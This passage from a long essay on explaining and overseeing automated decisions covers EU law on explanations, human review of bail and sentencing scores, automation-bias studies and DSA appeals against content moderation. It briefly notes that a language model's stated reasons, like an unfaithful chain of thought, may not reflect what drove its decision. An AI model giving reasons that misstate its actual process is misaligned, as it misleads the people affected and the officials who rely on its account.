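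Other researchers trace which parts of a model influenced an output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) maps these influences but calls its explanations incomplete, partly because the maps can underestimate how much one part affects another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model designed to let developers link a piece of output to words in the prompt, internal concepts and similar training examples. A court could use such evidence to decide what to investigate next, but it would be unwise to treat the evidence as proof of why a model refused somebody.

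### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what a company must tell someone about an automated decision and set the procedure for handling trade secrets. The customer, known as CK, wanted a phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had refused her because the firm's assessment found the opposite.

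A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the formula, her value for each factor and a list, covering a year, of other scores calculated in the same way. But the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", and that a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy it, because most people couldn't follow either. Even if the calculation is complex, the firm must explain concisely and clearly "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The firm must also explain any gap between the score it reported to her and the one it used.

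"Actually applied" is a demanding standard. If a company sent CK a LIME chart or a language model's stated reasons, it might be describing a different procedure from the one it used. The Court's suggestion to provide a counterfactual is practical, but the company can choose which one to disclose unless a regulator or court asks for more.

This right comes from the GDPR, so it covers solely automated decisions and generally not sentencing or parole. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the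 main elements is closer to justifying the decision than anything in the GDPR. Other laws can restrict the Article 86 right, and it doesn't cover ordinary content moderation.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed in 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the same list but is in a different chapter from the main duties for those systems, so a lawyer who wants to use it before that date should expect a dispute over whether it already applies.

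### Judges are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken.

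The first premise is more plausible than it sounds, because a judge's written reasons may be a rationalisation written after an intuitive decision, much like an unfaithful chain of thought. Hill replies that people and opaque AI are opaque in very different ways, so comparing how transparent they are doesn't address the worry. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard and identifies two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

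A judge's reasons are also useful even when they leave out the real cause of the sentence, because they commit the judge to a position, and an appeal court can reverse the sentence if that position is legally wrong. When a language model gives reasons, nobody is committed to them until an official adopts them.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unfair to demand a complete account of every calculation a program makes when nobody expects one from a judge's brain. But an auditor can change one fact about a defendant and run the program again, while a judge can't forget a defendant and sentence him again as if he were white. Counterfactuals are therefore much easier to get from software than from people, so it is reasonable to ask for better ones.

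## Testing whether human review changes anything

An explanation is useful only if someone can act on it, and institutions usually promise that an official will. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to see COMPAS scores on the understanding that the judge makes the final decision, and European law often entitles people to human intervention. An institution can measure whether its human reviewers improve the results, or change them at all.

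### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs the authority to change the result, which Louisiana's parole board lacks for prisoners whom TIGER rates as moderate risk. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the case, and the skill to know what the score measures and where it tends to fail.

Independent information matters just as much. A bail judge hears from the defence, which may raise facts missing from the software's data. A moderator who sees only a post and the model's reason for removing it can do little more than judge whether the reason sounds convincing.

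Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without being punished. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) argues that politicised selection of judges in Kentucky and Virginia gives them reasons to look tough on crime. Following a score's recommendation gives a judge an excuse if the decision turns out badly, but a judge who releases someone against it may face a scandal if that person commits a crime.

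Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that review will work. The doctors in Obermeyer's hospital study had medical training and the final say, but they corrected only a little of the software's bias.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments treat human oversight as the main safeguard against bad software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

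Green argues that people are bad at reviewing algorithmic advice. They reject good advice and accept bad advice, and training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. For example, London police who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing.

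Green's second argument is that a promise of review makes a faulty tool look safe. The agency then faces fewer questions about why it bought the tool, and the reviewer may take the blame. Green would require agencies to show in writing, before they use a tool, that it suits the decision and that people can in fact oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

There are some good objections to Green's argument. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating people with dignity or slowing a process down. Reviewers also sometimes do catch errors. Green cites staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and overrode many of their tool's errors. When there is no evidence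 that people and software work well together, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone, but they also make many mistakes.

Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. The stronger claim, that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, depends on the task and the reviewer, so it helps to look at what happened in particular courts.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial score since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, while Virginia adopted risk assessment statewide in 2002. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, both states wanted to reduce their jail and prison populations.

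In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied bail decisions before and after Kentucky's 2011 law. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. The news site The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

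An overall override rate would have hidden racial differences in how Kentucky judges used the scores. The Intercept also described 2019 research which found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson attributed this to judges reading "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges in Virginia responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores, although the judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version published later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

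Judges in Virginia departed from the recommendations in a consistent way, partly by being lenient with young defendants, who had a high risk of reoffending. Their leniency made the scores less useful for preventing crime, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because many people think the young are less to blame. An agency that records only the number of disagreements can't tell whether the scores were wrong or the reviewers cared about something else.

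Neither state introduced its scores at random, so other changes in the courts could explain some of these results.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. Chance determined whether the judge at a bail hearing saw the tool's scores and its recommendation to either require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

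The selective labels problem makes the judge's mistakes hard to count, but random assignment still lets researchers compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number $H$ would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The judge releases 500 of these people when the score is visible and 480 when it isn't, and so wrongly imposes bail on $H - 500$ people in the first group and $H - 480$ in the second. The difference is 20, whatever $H$ is. Researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, which is releasing someone who is then arrested.

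The preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the counts of agreement and disagreement.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose release | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
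| Tool chose release, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

When the judge saw the recommendation, agreement with it rose from about 70 to 75.5 per cent of cases. The judge required cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge was wrong about whether a defendant would commit a new crime.

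The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Overruling the tool therefore improved decisions, but the judge decided just as well without seeing its advice. A large language model tested in place of the judge also did worse. The preprint dates from October 2024, so a current model might do better.

An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the assessment made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. These are interim results from one county, but they fit the wider evidence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on software in criminal courts and concluded that the software has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The much larger gains that Kleinberg and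 colleagues reported for New York came from a simulation of a different model.

### Ignoring the score and deferring to it

A judge reviewing a score should be more likely to disagree with it when it is wrong. A judge who always follows the score fails as a reviewer because they add only formal approval. A judge who ignores a useful score also fails, wasting information that the public paid for and leaving defendants with whatever inconsistencies the score was supposed to reduce.

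Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation and is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and an override always reverses the recommendation.

| Reviewer | Overrides wrong outputs | Overrides right outputs | Overall override rate | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Overrides at random | 30% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Overrides selectively | 60% | 5% | 16% | 12% |

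The reviewer who overrides most often does the most damage. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees too often. That rule would flag a reviewer who almost always agrees, but not the one who overrides most often. It could also push careful reviewers to override good outputs to show that they are paying attention.

If $e$ is the tool's error rate and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review reduces errors only when

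$$\frac{P(\text{override} \mid \text{output wrong})}{P(\text{override} \mid \text{output right})} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If a tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. That threshold rises to 19 times at an error rate of 5 per cent and 99 times at 1 per cent, so a more accurate tool is harder for a reviewer to improve on. An agency with a very accurate tool may do better to restrict overrides to cases where the reviewer knows a specific fact that was missing from the tool's input.

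### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can test directly for automation bias by deliberately giving people bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice presented as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

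People who knew little about AI changed their answers after the algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow an algorithm's advice. But these rates include both good and bad advice, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgment.

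Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The study's more prominent figures, 3.9 and 9 per cent, appear to also include rounds in which the advice was right.

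Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. The original difference remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores, but some people in the public sample may not have been trying. Timing could also matter, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

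The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, this probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it isn't good evidence of widespread distrust of algorithms.

### Whether people and software do better together

The aircraft task is only one kind of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments on many tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on the better of the two when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

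Agencies often buy software because they think it outperforms their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to review and correct it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests giving a reviewer something specific to establish instead of asking whether the output looks right.

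The evidence on explanations seems contradictory. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when its output came with explanations. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which a transparent model made people worse at spotting its errors.

Explanations can make a reviewer's decisions more accurate overall while reducing the number of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 80 of the right outputs and corrects five of the ten wrong ones, so 85 final decisions are right. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 87 right outputs but corrects only two wrong ones, so 89 decisions are right. Accuracy improves because the reviewer defers to the tool more often, but the number of errors caught falls by more than half. Evidence of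 improved accuracy therefore doesn't show that explanations reduce over-reliance. An agency should measure errors caught separately from overall accuracy, especially if the remaining errors are serious.

### How volume uses up the time

The number of reviewers an agency needs is

$$R = \frac{N \times m}{T}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases per day, $m$ is the minutes each case needs, and $T$ is the minutes a reviewer can spend on cases in a day. Assume six hours of concentrated work, or 360 minutes, and 15 minutes for a proper review.

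| Cases per day | Time per case with 10 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 15 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15 minutes | 10 |
| 1,200 | 3 minutes | 50 |
| 3,600 | 1 minute | 150 |
| 10,800 | 20 seconds | 450 |
| 43,200 | 5 seconds | 1,800 |

Software can raise the number of cases from 240 to 10,800 almost overnight, but hiring and training 440 more reviewers might take years. The agency can still truthfully say that a person reviews every case. Officers also reportedly spent twenty seconds checking some proposed targets in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick checks were probably wrong.

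Courts were short of time before they had software. American bail hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). A judge can finish 60 three-minute hearings in three hours. Giving each defendant 15 minutes would take 15 hours, which is a six-hour day's work for two and a half judges.

A workload can also limit how often reviewers disagree with a tool, even if nobody forbids it. Suppose a reviewer must finish 120 cases in 360 minutes. Agreeing takes two minutes, but overriding takes 20 because the reviewer has to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Six overrides and 114 agreements take 348 minutes, and a seventh override would exceed the limit. The reviewer can therefore override only 5 per cent of cases, even if the tool is wrong in 20 per cent. Time spent on overrides should not count against a quota.

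If an agency can't afford enough reviewers, it should review fewer cases and review them properly. Ten reviewers who have one minute for each of 3,600 cases could instead spend 15 minutes on each of 240. Those 240 should include cases where a mistake would do the most harm, cases where the score is close to the threshold, and a random sample, because the software may also be wrong when the score is far from the threshold. The agency must then admit that nobody reviewed the other 3,360, which is more honest than counting a one-minute look as a review.

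### A procedure for testing review

An agency can run the following tests with its own staff, but someone who doesn't manage the reviewers or sell the software should analyse the results.

1. **Record the reviewer's view first.** The reviewer reads the file and enters a provisional decision before the software's output appears. Green cites evidence that this can also improve the final decision. If it takes too long for every case, the agency can do it for a random tenth.
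2. **Insert known errors.** The agency mixes in old cases whose right answer it knows, with a wrong output attached, and makes sure that no real person is affected. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the reviewers shouldn't be able to guess which cases are tests. Fifty planted errors give only a rough answer: if reviewers catch 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent.
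3. **Track overrides and what happens afterwards.** The log should show the original output, who changed it, in which direction and why. It should start before the case reaches the judge, because pretrial officers can also override risk assessments, as Riley (2024) found in interviews with 74 people who work in American pretrial systems. The agency should compare override rates by race and sex among people with the same score.
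4. **Hide the output at random.** This is the Dane County design, and it is the best way to find out whether the software improves decisions.
5. **Rotate the staff.** The agency should assign cases to reviewers by chance, move reviewers between types of case, and sometimes give two of them the same file. Large differences between reviewers then reflect their habits rather than their cases.

Some results are easy to misread on their own, so the agency should consider them together.

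| Result | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, and reviewers catch most planted errors | The tool is usually right and the review works | Keep testing |
| Few overrides, and reviewers miss most planted errors | Reviewers are deferring to the tool | Check their time, information and incentives, and stop describing the review as a safeguard |
| Many overrides, but no more often for planted errors than for right outputs | Reviewers are adding noise | Restrict overrides to stated reasons, or retrain the reviewers |
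| Final decisions almost always match the provisional ones, even when the output differs | Reviewers are ignoring the tool | Find out whether they distrust it or have other goals, and consider dropping it |
| Override rates differ by race among people with the same score | Reviewers may be adding bias, or the score may mean different things for each group | Check the outcomes for each group, then the reasons given |
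| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors on busy days | The agency has too few reviewers | Hire more or review fewer cases |

The agency should repeat the tests at least once a year, since Kentucky's judges changed their behaviour at first but gradually returned to their old habits. It should also decide in advance what share of planted errors reviewers must catch, and what it will do if they fall short. If the tool can keep someone in jail, the agency should by default suspend its use until reviewers meet that standard.

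## Giving notice and appeal when posts and accounts are removed

A bail judge sees each defendant before deciding, but a platform's software can remove a post before any person has read it. Human review comes afterwards, and often only if the user asks for it. To ask, the user has to know that the platform has acted, which rule it applied and where to object.

### From a post to a decision

Platforms first compare a new post with material they have already identified. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, gives the examples of certain phrases and known images, particularly of child sexual exploitation. A classifier or language model then estimates the chance that each remaining post breaks a rule.

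Staff set the score thresholds for each action. A platform might remove any post that scores above 95 per cent, send those between 60 and 95 to a human reviewer, and demote those between 40 and 60 by showing them to fewer people. Users can also report posts that the software let through. The author of a removed post can appeal, and in the European Union so can someone whose report the platform rejected. People seldom appeal against demotion, because the post still looks normal to its author.

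Sometimes the rule itself is hard to apply. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. Meta's software flagged a news video of the speech 45 times as possible incitement. One human reviewer decided that the video broke the rules and another decided that it didn't, so a classifier trained on their decisions would have been given contradictory labels for the same video. Meta's policy experts left it up, and the company's Oversight Board later agreed.

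### One million posts

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. A classifier correctly flags 950 of those (95 per cent) and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 (1 per cent). Only about 9 per cent of the 10,940 flagged posts break the rules.

The company could truthfully call this classifier 99 per cent accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

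Raising the threshold makes the flags more reliable but means more violations are missed. The figures in the last two rows below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 50 |
| Medium | 800 | 999 | 44% | 200 |
| High | 500 | 100 | 83% | 500 |

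A platform could use two thresholds, automatically removing the 600 posts above the high one and having people check the 10,340 between the two. Only about one in 23 of those would break the rules, so the reviewers would spend most of their day clearing harmless posts.

User reports help because reported posts are more likely to break the rules. If users report 10,000 posts and 1,000 of them break the rules, the same classifier at its low threshold flags 950 violations and 90 harmless posts, so 91 per cent of its flags are right. That figure is a bit high, since harmless posts that annoy people enough to be reported are probably harder to classify.

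Mistaken removals also add up for people who post a lot. At the medium threshold, each harmless post has a 0.1 per cent chance of removal. Someone who publishes 1,000 harmless posts a year has about a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one and an 8 per cent chance of losing three or more, which could end the account if the platform bans people after three violations. These figures assume that errors are random, but a classifier tends to repeat the same mistake, so an artist who posts nudes runs a much higher risk and most people a much lower one.

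### Language models as moderators

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled posts, so a platform that changes a rule needs new labels. A language model can read the written rule along with the post and give a reason for its answer. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that do this with whatever policy a platform supplies. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better, and that its models might be too slow and expensive to run on every post.

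Cost matters less if the language model checks only the posts that a cheaper classifier has flagged. Suppose it reviews the 10,940 flagged posts, clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones and confirms 90 per cent of the violations. The platform then removes 855 violations and about 500 harmless posts, so 63 per cent of its removals are right, compared with 9 per cent if it removed every flagged post. The improvement will be smaller if both programs misclassify the same posts, such as those in which a group uses a slur jokingly about itself.

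In 2025 Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people, and found that the systems often disagreed about whether the same sentence was hateful. Newer models may agree more, but choosing a model is still partly a policy decision. A platform should therefore test a new model on old cases before switching to it, and publish which kinds of post would be treated differently.

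Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI for these decisions but keep people central to the most critical ones, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, asked the company whether a person would check every appeal, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also ruled on the appeal, but Meta didn't answer. A language model could write each banned user a fluent explanation, but the tests on loan applications showed that the stated reason may not be what drove the decision.

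### What European law promises the user

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others since February 2024. It sets out a chain of safeguards:

1. **A statement of reasons.** The platform must tell the user what it did, the facts it relied on, the law or term of service it applied, whether it used automation, and how to object.
2. **An internal appeal.** Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide it by automated means alone.
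3. **An outside dispute body.** National regulators certify independent bodies to review the platform's decision. Their rulings aren't binding, but the platform must engage with them in good faith. The user can still go to court.
4. **A public database.** Platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a database that anyone can search.
5. **Audits and fines.** Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, in addition to their risk assessments. The European Commission can fine them if they break the Act.

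Enarsson argues that the Act mostly requires transparency and seldom explicitly requires a person to consider the context of a post. Some of the responsibility therefore falls on users, who have to request human review. This works reasonably well for a professional photographer with a lawyer, but less well for a teenager who has never heard of the Act.

The Act also leaves the rules largely to the companies. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms rather than in response to reports of illegal content. Many of the posts affected may also have been illegal, since the terms usually ban illegal material. But a user who appeals is normally arguing about a rule that the company wrote and can change.

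### Fines and promises

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. Its reasons included a paid blue tick that misled users about who was genuine and an advertising archive that researchers couldn't use properly (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X and its owner, Elon Musk, have challenged the fine at the EU's General Court (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*).

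In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for a campaign group, explains that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. In October the Commission accepted a plan for Temu to study whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

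Neither fine was for wrongly removing anything. The case closest to that problem concerned appeals on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that people appealing couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Meta offered changes, and the Commission made them binding on 30 November 2026, with four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will get a text box and can attach up to three files. They will also reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

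Meta's appeal form had no room for an argument, so the text box is a real improvement, but the commitments don't specify who will read what users write there. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to explain who checks the evidence and how much of the checking is automated. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant.

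### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

According to the Commission's February 2026 figures, users appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30 per cent. This percentage covers only the decisions users appealed against, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions.

The reversal rate covers only the decisions that users appealed, a small share of the billions that platforms report to the public database. People who think they have done nothing wrong are also more likely to appeal than spammers. The rate can therefore be misleading, as the example of two hypothetical platforms shows.

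| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 1,000 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 1,900 | 800 |
| Removals reversed | 995 | 240 |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Reversal rate | 34% | 20% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes but has the lower reversal rate, because its appeal form discourages appeals and its hurried reviewers correct only half of the wrongful removals that reach them. If a regulator treated a high reversal rate as misconduct, platforms could comply most easily by rejecting more appeals.

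To measure the error rate, an independent auditor has to check a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to tell Platform A from Platform B, since an error rate of 5 per cent would be measured as roughly 3 to 7 per cent. The auditor would also need a sample of posts that the platform left up, to estimate how much rule-breaking content it misses.

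### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the certified dispute bodies. It is independent, but it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The centre's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre had decided more than 10,200 by the end of March.

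| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases it could review. Default decisions should not count as reversals, because nobody had looked at the post in those cases. Including them would raise the figure to 88 per cent. The Centre's first report, in 2025, did include them, which is how it arrived at an overturn rate of more than three-quarters.

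The 59 per cent figure combines very different disputes. The Centre overturned 52 per cent of nearly 600 decisions to remove a post, and 63 per cent of more than 2,100 decisions to leave one up. Many of the disputes about posts left up came from campaign groups, which choose posts they think break the rules. Three such groups submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned the decision in 68 per cent of them. About two-thirds of the reviewed cases about posts left up concerned hate speech. The Centre overturned 70 per cent of those decisions and just under half of the rest.

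The process worked worst for account suspensions. More than 5,000 disputes were eligible, but the Centre decided fewer than 150 on the evidence because platforms rarely sent the relevant content. It overturned the platform's decision in 35 per cent of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* that platforms often blame "operational limitations".

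A company's excuse that it can't locate the post for which it banned someone is hard to accept, because it then can't have given that person a proper statement of reasons. The excuse may be true in some cases, such as when the company banned an account for a pattern of activity rather than a single post. The company should then disclose the pattern.

A user who formally wins by default may still be locked out, so the decision isn't much use to them. Platforms don't consistently tell the Centre whether they have followed its rulings. After more than 1,000 rulings on the three campaign groups' cases, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. One fix would be to make default decisions binding, so a platform that sends nothing within 30 days has to restore the account. Scammers would exploit this if platforms ignored their cases, but platforms could prevent that by sending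 the evidence.

### Accounts that disappear

Losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post. In May 2026, Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, discovered that Instagram had disabled the accounts of a podcast and an equipment-lending project. Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to them without giving a specific reason. The appeal link led to a message that Meta was already reviewing documents, although Soza Martínez hadn't submitted any. Links between accounts help platforms catch spammers who run hundreds of them, but they also mean that a mistake about one account can disable the others linked to it.

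Ströbele Romero's report also describes PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform in Hamburg. Its founder paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support, but reached a person only once, and that person couldn't help. Meta says that it gives reasons as the law requires and disables accounts only for persistent violations or serious safety risks.

Similar complaints come from well beyond Germany. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes how Meta banned an English-teaching page with almost a million followers without identifying the post that broke its rules, then rejected the appeal. In Germany, the regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the Act in 2025, most commonly about accounts restricted without adequate reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows how many harmless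 accounts they disable.

In the best-known case, Instagram disabled the account of the "No Kings" organisers on 17 October 2026, the day of their nationwide protests against President Trump. The ban lasted only hours, and the organisers accused Meta of censorship. Ballweber (2026) reports in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* that Meta apologised and said its AI had detected unusual activity and flagged the account as a possible bot. Dobler (2026) reports in *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz* that Meta traced the ban to a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These explanations could both be true if the organisers had connected an AI agent to the account.

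A burst of activity is a poor proxy for being a bot on the day of a protest, when any organiser would post more than usual. An appeal would probably be too slow to repair the damage from a wrongful ban, as Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. A platform could instead ask the holder of a suspected bot account to prove that they are a person, and limit how fast the account can post in the meantime. It could reserve immediate bans for accounts that would be dangerous to leave up.

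### The Oversight Board

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that takes a small number of cases from users and the company. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations, so even if the Board has a photograph restored, Meta can keep using the classifier that removed it.

Meta's Oversight Board ruled on the suspension of Donald Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts in May 2021, but it did not begin to review permanently disabled accounts until 2026. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board raised "due process concerns" in an opinion of 4 June that year. The Board criticised how openly and consistently Meta handles bans, and found that Meta Verified didn't give people an effective way to recover an account. After the "No Kings" ban, the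 Board's co-chairs issued a public statement on Meta's handling of the account and of Brazil's elections. In December the Board took up another ban, on an account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The Board will therefore have to consider fair procedure for an unsympathetic user.

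In Bovens's terms the Board is a real forum, because it questions Meta and publishes its judgments. Its weakness is scale, because even if it decided every case it heard perfectly, nearly everyone with a complaint would have to rely on Meta to apply the Board's reasoning to their own cases.

### Removing too much and too little

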